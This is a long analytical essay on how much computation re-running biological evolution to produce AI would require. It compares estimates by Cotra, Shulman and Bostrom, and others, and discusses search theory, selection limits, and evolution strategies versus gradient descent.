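| Electrically realistic neurons (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure is consistent with their inputs, but the lower one is about a thousand times too low. For 10^31 to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they divided by 1,000 to account for the abstract models but forgot to multiply by the 1,000 FLOP/s that this was meant to reduce.

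The correction supports their claim that a century of progress in computing would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a century would very nearly close the gap with the printed low end of 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 almost 190.

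A one-year replay also has a speed problem that extra machines would not solve. They can simulate more animals side by side, but each generation can be simulated only after its parents. A neuron's signal lasts about a millisecond, so at a billion times natural speed the computer would have a picosecond to simulate it. A single cycle of a 3 GHz chip takes over 300 picoseconds. At a thousand times natural speed, a rerun would take a million years. The one-year figure is therefore best treated as a measure of total computation, and anyone who wanted to finish in a human lifetime would have to shorten the history as well as speed it up.

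### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI differs from general AI because it is defined by its impact rather than its ability, but Cotra used human intelligence as a guide to what it would take. She compared the training computation with several biological quantities. The largest was the evolution anchor, which is all the computation done by nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. Her median estimate for it is about 10^41 FLOP.

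She did not think this was the most likely answer. She gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast, according to *grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The forecast's central date was in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers implausible.

Her derivation, which Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes in full, has only three inputs:

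- **Time.** The first nervous systems probably appeared around 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
- **Population.** There are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms, so she takes 10^21 animals alive at a time.
- **Speed.** She assumes that each one performs 10^4 FLOP/s.

The animals together therefore perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

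Cotra checked whether a worm could represent the whole animal kingdom by comparing nematodes with humans, who are at the other end of the scale. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the figure for nematodes. But for most of evolution there were few or no humans, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so the average animal in the history of life was tiny.

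After the correction, the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is almost the same as Cotra's estimate. Their 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each perform 10^25 FLOP/s, the same rate as in Cotra's estimate. The totals differ only because Shulman and Bostrom count a billion years, which is about three times as long as Cotra's 10^16 seconds. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates imply different amounts of computation per neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s works out at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would have performed 10^43 FLOP.

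Nobody knows which conversion rate is right. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that estimates of the human brain's speed alone run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An estimate that depends on such a conversion could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude, even if it counted every animal on Earth correctly.

### How long growth would take to close the gap

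For comparison, Ahuja and Schmidt quote an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one of the largest published estimates for a single model. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform that much computation every 50 seconds.

The figure grew 24-fold in the 28 months between those two models, or nearly fourfold a year. If the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in about 24 years and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range in about 41. Some newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, but each extra factor of ten brings these dates forward by less than two years. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI counted a ten-billion-fold increase between 2010 and 2022, nearly sevenfold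 a year, and at that rate the 24 years would shrink to 17.

Neither rate can last that long, because most of the growth has come from spending more money. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so the same money would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. For computation to grow fourfold a year, developers would also have to triple their spending annually. Cotra expected a large run to cost a billion dollars in 2025. If spending tripled each year from there, a run would cost more than 200 billion dollars, roughly 1 per cent of the United States economy, in under five years. After about ten years, it would cost 100 trillion dollars, about what the whole world produces in a year. That run would use about 10^33 FLOP, which is still a hundred million times too small.

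Cotra allowed for this by capping both trends. According to Epoch AI, she limited spending to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP and expected the price of computation to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. If spending rose 200-fold from Grok 4's level and the price fell a million-fold, developers could afford a run of about 10^35 FLOP, or somewhat more as the economy grows. They would need better algorithms to go further. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, reports that Cotra assumed better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude. If every trend reached its limit, the anchor would only just come within reach towards the end of the century.

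These caps are guesses. Someone may invent a radically cheaper kind of computer, or prices may stop falling much sooner. But a few more years of AI's recent growth won't provide the full amount of computation needed to repeat evolution.

### The cost of simulating a world

Both estimates cover only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation has to compute the stimuli as well. A rerun of evolution needs a simulated world, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. He thought that including this might raise the estimates by "many, many orders of magnitude", but did not know how many.

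His two examples are the game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer built only for simulating the atmosphere, which runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running them for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^32 FLOP respectively, both negligible next to Cotra's 10^41 for the brains. However, 10^21 animals cannot share one game of Minecraft. If each had its own, the games would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. So depending on how much detail each animal needs, the environment could add almost nothing to Cotra's figure or multiply it by about fifty million.

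If simulating the environment took 10^25 FLOP/s, it would use as much computation as the brains. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, so a plot ten metres square would get four times what Minecraft needs. This seems ample for an animal the size of a dog. But each square metre would contain two million nematodes, leaving only 10,000 FLOP/s per nematode to simulate its soil, food, predators and body.

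Cotra expected the environment to require substantially less computation than the agent living in it, as is plainly true for a system trained on text. Misha Yagudin, whose comments Sempere reports, added that the environment matters only if it requires at least as much computation as the brains. Ten times as much would be a mistake in the estimate, and 10^10 times as much would be a disaster. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would resemble nature at all. They thought it would probably be more efficient to use an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving over fast instincts or sharp eyesight, and noted that AI programs already work in very abstract worlds, such as symbolic mathematics and simple games.

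This reply is reasonable, but it loses some of the estimate's appeal, because evolution on Earth is known to have produced intelligence and nobody knows whether evolution in a simplified artificial world would. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into the same difficulty when they spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that would be enough. They could not decide how finely to simulate it, how large to make it or which periods to skip. A smaller planet, for example, has fewer habitats and fewer animals in which useful mutations can appear. They concluded that any answer would reflect speculation about what evolution needed rather than what it actually took.

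Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, lists two more omissions. A simulation needs a range of possible brain designs that includes the ones evolution explored, and it needs bodies, or at least senses and limbs, to connect the brains to the world. She did not expect the simulated world to be a technological obstacle, but thought it could take up a significant share of the computation.

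Using real robots would avoid the need to simulate physics. Shulman and Bostrom mention this idea but reject it because robots operate in real time and would need perhaps millions of years to repeat important stages of evolution. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

### Simulating every molecule

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound* takes the objection much further. Meandering Moose argues that neurons deserve special treatment when a brain is learning, because each computation in the brain changes what it knows. Evolution instead changes DNA from one generation to the next. An animal's thoughts affect its DNA's success in the same way as its heart, its digestion and the weather do, so on this view there is no reason to count only the neurons.

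He therefore proposes to simulate the atoms:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^70, but its own inputs yield 10^60, a correction Ahuja and Schmidt also make. They add that 1 FLOP/s per atom is almost certainly too low, because atoms affect one another. They also say the factor of a million for the rest of the world looks arbitrary.

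10^60 is an implausibly high estimate of the computation general AI requires, and Meandering Moose doesn't expect anyone to need that much. An engineer can reward animals for finding food without simulating the chemistry of digestion, as long as the chemistry doesn't affect which brains do well. But 10^41 is an estimate of the work done by only one part of evolution, so his point about DNA does show that it isn't a true upper bound on the computation needed to simulate the whole process. A simulation may or may not have to reproduce the other parts.

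### What an energy bound limits

Ege Erdil suggested a different way to find an upper limit, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe. Physical computation uses energy, and the Earth gets a known amount from the Sun. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. His calculation goes like this:

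- The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
- At 3 K, about the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three more.
- Real physical systems work far above the theoretical minimum of energy, which takes off four or five.
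- Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which takes off two or three.

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow this down by replacing the theoretical minimum with an efficiency that biology achieves. They divided the energy a human brain uses by the number of FLOP it performs, and did the same for the whole body. They reasoned that humans should convert energy into computation better than the average patch of sunlit ocean, so human efficiency gives an upper bound for the planet. They obtained 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 using the body, both a little below Cotra's figure.

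These numbers are difficult to reproduce. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, 4 × 10^33 joules, would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their bound. Their model must contain either large further reductions or a mistake. Applying Erdil's allowance for energy that did not contribute to evolution reduces the 2 × 10^47 to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, which agrees well with his own figure. So 10^45 is the safer number to use, and the energy argument is not a good reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

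Even a correct energy bound limits only how much computation could have taken place on Earth. A simulation could need more, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. Water falls without any calculation, for example, but a computer would have to do a great deal of arithmetic to predict every splash. This is why Meandering Moose's figure of 10^60 FLOP is 10^15 times Erdil's bound. Ahuja and Schmidt accept this point, and also don't know which natural events should count as processing information. A neuron firing presumably does, but they are unsure about an extinction or the loss of a gene from a population.

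The bound is also not an estimate of how much energy an engineer would need. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about a kilowatt gets 10^12 FLOP from a joule, which makes it about fifty times less efficient than the brain in the calculation above. Performing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP on such chips would take 10^29 joules, or all the energy that the Earth receives in 25,000 years. Evolution could perform its computation partly because it had a billion years of sunlight. These figures all describe a single planet's history, so if intelligence evolved on Earth partly by luck, repeating the process reliably would take more computation. Erdil thought that allowing for luck would add at most six orders of magnitude.

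### What engineers could leave out

A rerun of evolution could be less wasteful than the original. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and intelligence is only one way to do that. Shulman and Bostrom note that a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much selection goes into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Populations can also get stuck with a design that no small change would improve. Engineers could notice this and disrupt the population, or prevent it by giving the animals intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

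They also mention that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations have similar effects. Avoiding lethal mutations would probably save less computation than it seems, because many of them kill an animal before it has much of a brain, and such animals add almost nothing to a count of neural computation.

Shorter tests could reduce the computation further. Shulman and Bostrom think a fitness function could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. If a simulated worm would live for ten days (about 10^6 seconds), but a 100-second test is enough to judge it, the shorter test reduces computation by four orders of magnitude. This works only for abilities that can be observed quickly. Cotra suggested that transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection refined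 over generations of several years, such as learning a complicated new skill over a long period. Testing that ability may take nearly as long as the learning itself.

Altogether, Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the savings could for all anyone knew be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The effect on the estimates is as follows:

| Starting estimate (FLOP) | Save 5 orders | Save 10 orders | Save 25 orders |
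|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most abstract neurons: 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons: 4 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |

If the computation could be cut by five orders of magnitude, the version of evolution that needs the least would still take billions of times more than Grok 4's training. A cut of ten orders would leave a gap of about 20,000-fold, which would close in seven years if training computation grew fourfold each year. With a cut of 25 orders, a single AI chip could repeat evolution in ten seconds. Perhaps some program could do that, but finding it would take a great deal of knowledge about intelligence, so the approach would hardly rely on brute force.

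The savings in the table also overlap. Anyone who starts from the most abstract neuron model has already assumed that most of a neuron's detail doesn't matter, and can't count that saving again.

Some ways of reducing the computation, such as making food plentiful or removing parasites, require almost no knowledge, but others require a lot. To design a smooth series of intelligence tests, engineers must know which simple abilities lead to more general ones, and that is knowledge of the general principles of intelligence. If they get it wrong, evolution will produce animals that are very good at the tests and at nothing else. So the computation needed to repeat evolution depends on how much people already understand, and the full 10^41 is closer to the amount needed if they understand nothing.

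Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10 per cent to 3, because evolution is inefficient and he expects developers to use better methods than evolutionary search.

### "Crystal Nights"

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) described what a rerun of evolution with less computation might look like. He imagined that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects that actually used 10^23 FLOP could use 10^35, and asked what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time. One of his five answers, "Crystal Nights", named after a short story, is meant for the case where ordinary neural networks turn out to lack something essential that only a search as wide as evolution's will find.

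The builders would make a planet-sized virtual world, with physics much better than any video game's, though not perfect. They would fill it with primitive creatures with many different kinds of bodies and brains. Each creature would carry a virtual genome, a library of code modules that parents could exchange through sexual reproduction. Then the builders would let the world run, for a billion simulated years if necessary.

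Cotra's estimate for this is 10^41 FLOP and the budget is 10^35, so the builders have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo proposes several ways to do it:

- They could begin with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually. He thinks this would plausibly save one or two orders of magnitude at least.
- They could make big brains cheap to run, with no skull or birth canal to limit their size. Animals might come back to life a few times after dying, or pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring.
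- They could ban wasteful competition, such as the race for bigger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck.
- They could scatter monoliths around the world that hand out food to animals that solve reasoning puzzles. Kokotajlo compares this with dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection changed wolves.

He expects that a team of experts would think of more, since he is a philosopher and not an evolutionary biologist.

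Only the first item has a number, so the others would have to account for the remaining four or five orders of magnitude. The first item also requires the most assumptions. If the search is supposed to discover how brains work, the builders can't start with large-brained animals unless they already know how to make one. Copying a real animal's brain would require a map of it, and probably knowledge of its mechanisms too.

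Dog breeding suggests that selection can change animals quickly, but it is weaker evidence that selection can quickly produce new traits, because breeders have mostly exaggerated or weakened traits that wolves already had in some degree. Rewarding puzzle-solving with food could likewise make good puzzle-solvers common very quickly once some exist, but producing the first one may take much longer.

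Simulating the world would also take too much computation. Spread over a billion years, 10^35 FLOP allows about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. On an Earth-sized planet, that is about 6,000 FLOP/s per square metre for the animals and their surroundings together. It would be enough to run about six million copies of Minecraft, with nothing left for brains. The builders could therefore have better physics than a video game, a full-sized planet, or a billion years of evolution, but not all three.

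A smaller version would fit within this budget. A million animals with brains that run at 10^12 FLOP/s, each with its own Minecraft-sized world, could evolve for about two billion years. A million animals with brains as fast as Cotra's estimate for a human, 10^15 FLOP/s, could evolve for about three million years, which is half the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Whether either would be enough depends on how large a population evolution needs, which we can't learn by adding up past computation.

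Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI in his scenario at 90 per cent. That estimate covers all five of his projects, not just "Crystal Nights", and most of them rely on ordinary training. He said he could imagine all five failing only if finding the necessary mental structure required a blind search too large even for "Crystal Nights".

Actual experiments are much smaller than Cotra's calculation, which has 10^21 animals. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, describes a virtual world at Harvard's Kempner Institute with about a million grid cells and 10,000 agents. The researchers set no goals for the agents, but behaviours such as travelling long distances for resources still emerged. Large, stable environments were key to this, so shrinking the world to save computation might prevent such behaviours from emerging.

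## Why is blind search expensive, and what makes it cheaper?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is far more computation than anyone can buy, but a truly blind search would get almost nowhere with it. Evolution must have had some advantage over random search, and anyone who wants to repeat its success with less computation needs to know what that advantage was.

### Trying every program

A computer program is a string of bits, and there are 2^L strings of L bits. Suppose, very generously, that a computer could test a whole program with a single FLOP. Here is the longest program it could find by trying every string:

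| Computation | FLOP | Longest program (bits) | Length in typed characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI chip for a day | 9 × 10^19 | 66 | 8 |
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10^26 | 88 | 11 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 136 | 17 |
| Erdil's energy bound for the Earth | 10^45 | 149 | 18 |

A thousand times more computation lets a blind search cover programs only about ten bits longer, or a little over one character. Some programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them in advance. A computer that tested programs one after another, waiting for each to finish, would eventually get stuck on one that never stops.

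In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that avoids getting stuck. It runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. A program of *l* bits gets a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time, and a suitable code for writing programs keeps these fractions from adding up to more than one. If some program would solve the problem in *t* steps on its own, including the time to check the answer, the search finds the answer after about

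2^*l* × *t* steps

Levin's search therefore takes at most 2^*l* times as long as the best program, however large the problem is. Theorists usually ignore constant factors like 2^*l*, and by that standard no method is faster. In practice, the factor makes the search too slow for all but very short programs. If the program has 20 bits and runs for a second, the search can take 12 days. If it has 1,000 bits, about as many as a long sentence, the search can take 10^301 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Levin's search also needs a quick, automatic way to check answers, which nobody has for general intelligence.

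But the length of a program depends on the language. Suppose a routine takes 200 bits to write out, and somebody designs a language with a ten-bit command for it. Any program that uses the routine becomes 190 bits shorter, and the search for that program becomes 2^190 times faster. Knowing which routines are likely to be useful can therefore speed up the search far more than any faster computer. In the early 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber built a version of Levin's search that reused its solutions to earlier problems as routines. After learning a simple recursive task, it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs.

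### Baum's argument about genomes

The computer scientist Eric Baum made a similar argument about evolution in his book *What Is Thought?* (2004). He estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each one tested a single genome, 10^40 creatures could try every possible sequence of only 133 bits, or 66 letters of DNA. A typical gene has a thousand letters or more. Baum concluded that evolution cannot have searched the space of genomes by brute force and must have exploited structure in that space.

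Many different genomes would work equally well, so evolution did not have to find one exact sequence. But for blind search to succeed within 10^40 attempts, about one in 10^40 random strings of DNA would have to produce an intelligent animal, which is very hard to believe.

Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* has a well-known example of how structure helps. A computer has to find the line "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40, so a blind search would need about as many attempts as Baum's highest estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived. Dawkins's program copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and then copied that one in the same way. It found the line in 43 generations.

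The program succeeded because strings with more correct letters got better scores. If it had scored only the complete line, selection could not have favored one string over another until the line appeared by chance. Dawkins pointed out that his example is misleading, since evolution has no target sentence to compare animals with. Baum's argument requires only that improvements often lie close to designs that already work.

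Genomes also have structure. Some genes switch on the development of a whole body part, so one mutation can make a fruit fly grow a leg where an antenna should be. Evolution can therefore combine parts that already work. An engineer who starts from random programs has no such parts and must design them or use computation to evolve them.

Mathematicians have proved, roughly, that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems (the "no-free-lunch" theorems). A method that does well on some problems must therefore suit their structure. Baum thought that minds work for a related reason: a compact program that copes with a huge variety of situations has captured some of the world's structure. If he was right, evolution is good evidence that the problem of finding intelligence has structure a search can use, but it does little to show that brute force alone would be enough.

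### How much selection learns in a generation

Biologists and computer scientists have also tried to measure how fast selection can accumulate information. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the children can reproduce on average. Reducing 16 to two takes three halvings, which is three bits of selection pressure.

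In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay worked out what selection can do in a simple model. A genome has G bits, and a creature's fitness is the number of bits with the right value. Each generation produces twice as many children as can survive, and the fitter half live, which amounts to one bit of selection pressure. Let *f* be the fraction of bits that are right.

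Without sex, children differ from their parents only through mutation. Once most bits are right, most mutations do harm, so the mutation rate has to stay low and selection has little variation to work with. At the best rate, the number of right bits per genome grows in each generation by about

1 / (4(2*f* − 1))

With sex, each child takes each bit at random from one of its two parents. Children then vary a great deal without any mutation, and good bits from different families can come together in one genome. The gain is about

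0.62 × √(G × *f* × (1 − *f*))

A genome of 10,000 bits with three-quarters of them right gains half a correct bit per generation without sex and 27 with it. Going from a random genome to a perfect one takes about G generations without sex and 2.5√G with it, where G is the number of bits in the genome. For 10,000 bits, that is about 10,000 generations without sex and 250 with it. For a million bits, it is about a million and 2,500.

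These gains assume that each bit adds to fitness separately. In real genomes, the best version of one gene often depends on which other genes are present, so sex can break up good combinations as well as create them. MacKay's figure for sexual reproduction is therefore best read as what selection can achieve on an unusually easy problem.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measured information by how far selection shifts the likely outcome of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. On this measure,

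information gained per generation ≤ *k* × N × C

Here N is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally the population reproduces, and equals one bit when the fitter half leave all the offspring. Older limits lacked the factor of N because they described strong selection on individual genes. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection spread over many genes is much more efficient. By their formula, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in about a million generations, but they thought this unlikely to have happened, since some selection was strong and some reversed earlier gains.

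They also noted that in a genetic algorithm N is the number of fitness tests in each generation. If the fitter half breed, a test can therefore yield at most two bits, so accumulating Kurzweil's 400 million bits would take at least 200 million tests. If each test simulated 20 years of a human-sized brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, together they would take 1.3 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly a billion times less than Cotra's anchor. This is a minimum, and a search gets near it only if almost every test provides useful guidance.

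### Valiant's evolvability

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, who founded a mathematical theory of learning from examples, asked which targets selection can reach in a reasonable time. He treated evolution as a restricted form of learning. His model assumes that every situation an organism might meet has a best response. The organism's genes determine its actual responses, and its performance is how well those match the best ones on average. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations. Selection keeps one that noticeably improves performance or, if none does, one that makes little difference.

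Valiant called a class of targets evolvable if this process gets close to the best responses from any starting point, with the number of generations, the population size and the number of experiences growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Most learners can use each mistake to work out what went wrong, but selection acts only on overall performance. What can evolve is therefore only part of what can be learned.

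For example, in the parity problem, a light is connected to some of 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of those switches are on. Each candidate is a guess about which switches are connected. Any wrong guess predicts the light correctly in exactly half of the possible switch settings, even if it is wrong about only one switch. No wrong guess scores better than another, so selection has to find the right guess among 2^100 by luck. Someone who can see individual settings, and whether the light is on in each, can treat them as equations and solve them with simple algebra after little more than 100 observations.

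Valiant also proved that some simple rules are evolvable, such as "respond when A, C and F are all present", if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Nobody has shown whether the design of a brain is more like these rules or more like parity. Learning evolved in several lineages, which suggests that at least part of the route to a brain had useful intermediate steps.

Gradient descent usually has trouble with parity too, because its slopes contain almost no information about which switches matter. It has an advantage over simulated evolution on problems where small changes make a measurable difference.

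### The cost of guessing a direction

Simulated evolution usually throws away its failures. Evolution strategies also learn from them, by moving away from changes that scored badly. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI popularised a version for neural networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Its update is

θ_new = θ + α × (1/(*n*σ)) × Σ F(θ + σε_i) × ε_i

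Here θ is the list of all the network's parameters, and each ε_i is a list of random numbers of the same length. The computer makes *n* changed copies of the network, with σ setting the size of the changes, and F gives the score of each copy. The computer then multiplies each random list by its copy's score, adds up the results and moves θ in the direction of the sum, with α setting the step size.

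A small example shows how much depends on the random numbers. The earlier problem was to find *a* and *b* so that *a* × input + *b* turns 1 into 5 and 2 into 8. We start again at (5, 1), where the error is 10, and use minus the error as the score. We set σ to 0.1 and α to 0.05, and try each random change in both directions to reduce the noise.

- Suppose the random list is (1, 0.5). The copies are (5.1, 1.05) and (4.9, 0.95), with errors of 11.885 and 8.285. The update estimates the slopes of the error as 18 and 9, where the true slopes are 14 and 8. The new parameters are (4.1, 0.55), and the error falls to 0.685.
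- Suppose it is (−0.5, 1) instead. The copies have errors of 10.1025 and 9.9025, and the estimated slopes are −0.5 and 1. The new parameters are (5.025, 0.95), and the error falls only to 9.95.

The first guess happened to beat a step of gradient descent, which reduces the error to 1.45, and the second barely helped. Averaging over many random lists gives the true slopes. Two parameters don't require many lists, but in a large network almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. The computer needs about as many pairs of copies as there are parameters to make the random error in the estimate as small as the slope itself.

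Gradient descent gets all the slopes at once. Scoring a simple network on one example takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and calculating the slopes as well brings the total to about 6. An estimate from one pair of copies for every parameter takes 4 FLOP multiplied by the square of the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Gradient descent (FLOP) | Evolution strategies (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
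| 1,000 | 6,000 | 4 × 10^6 | 670 |
| 1 million | 6 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^12 | 670,000 |
| 1 billion | 6 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^18 | 670 million |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^24 | 670 billion |

With a billion parameters, a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need six microseconds for the gradient and over an hour for the estimate.

This comparison can understate how well evolution strategies work. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score, which may be far fewer than the number of parameters. That may be why evolution strategies can adjust a language model with billions of parameters after gradient descent has already trained it. A rough estimate of the slopes can also be enough for a small step. But a great many directions probably matter when training a large network from scratch, which gives gradient descent an enormous advantage.

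### When evolution still has the advantage

Simulated evolution can still work on problems that don't provide the slopes gradient descent needs. For example, a neuron model that either fires or stays silent has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs an artificial substitute. The slope may also be unavailable because the design runs inside a physical machine or a simulator whose equations the computer can't differentiate.

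Evolution can also be competitive when rewards arrive late. If a robot takes a thousand actions and then falls over, standard reinforcement learning has to work out which ones caused the fall, and its slope estimates get noisier as the number of actions grows. Evolution strategies compare whole attempts, so their estimates don't get noisier in this way. The work also divides easily among many machines, because each can recreate the others' random numbers and needs to share only its scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 processor cores to train a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes.

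Evolution also suits discrete designs. A network can have two or three layers but not 2.4, and half a line of code usually does nothing. Evolution can add a layer, swap two instructions or copy a module, then measure the result. Researchers often use it for such choices and use gradient descent for the numerical parameters. Neither method helps much when nearly every candidate gets the same score.

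### The claim that learning human-like cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues claimed to have proved that no computationally feasible search can produce human-like AI from data. Their argument covers any method of learning from examples of human behaviour, so it would rule out both gradient descent and simulated evolution.

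They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm A, no longer than a given limit, that does somewhat better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*)

In this formula, *s* is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. The first term on the right is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as *n*, the size of the situations, grows, but no faster than 1 over a fixed power of *n*. The standard is deliberately low, so if meeting even this standard is intractable, building real human-like AI should be harder.

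Van Rooij and colleagues then connected the task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of inputs and one-bit answers, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that an efficient solution to this problem would also give efficient solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for her own task, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore concluded that she cannot have such a method.

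Guerzhoy (2024) argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the problem halfway through. The informal version is about examples of human behaviour, but the formal version requires a method that works on any examples that some program can generate reasonably fast, including deliberately scrambled ones. Dr Ingenia's method could work on examples of human behaviour and fail on scrambled ones. The proof then shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

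He tested the proof by replacing human-like cognition with image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that a computer can't learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning whether an image is lighter or darker than average grey.

Guerzhoy pointed out that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, which excludes nearly all the arbitrary patterns that the proof relies on. A defender of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input beyond recognition. Guerzhoy replied that people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Removing the steps or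 hiding a secret key makes the task impossible, but then it is no longer an interesting test of learning human cognition.

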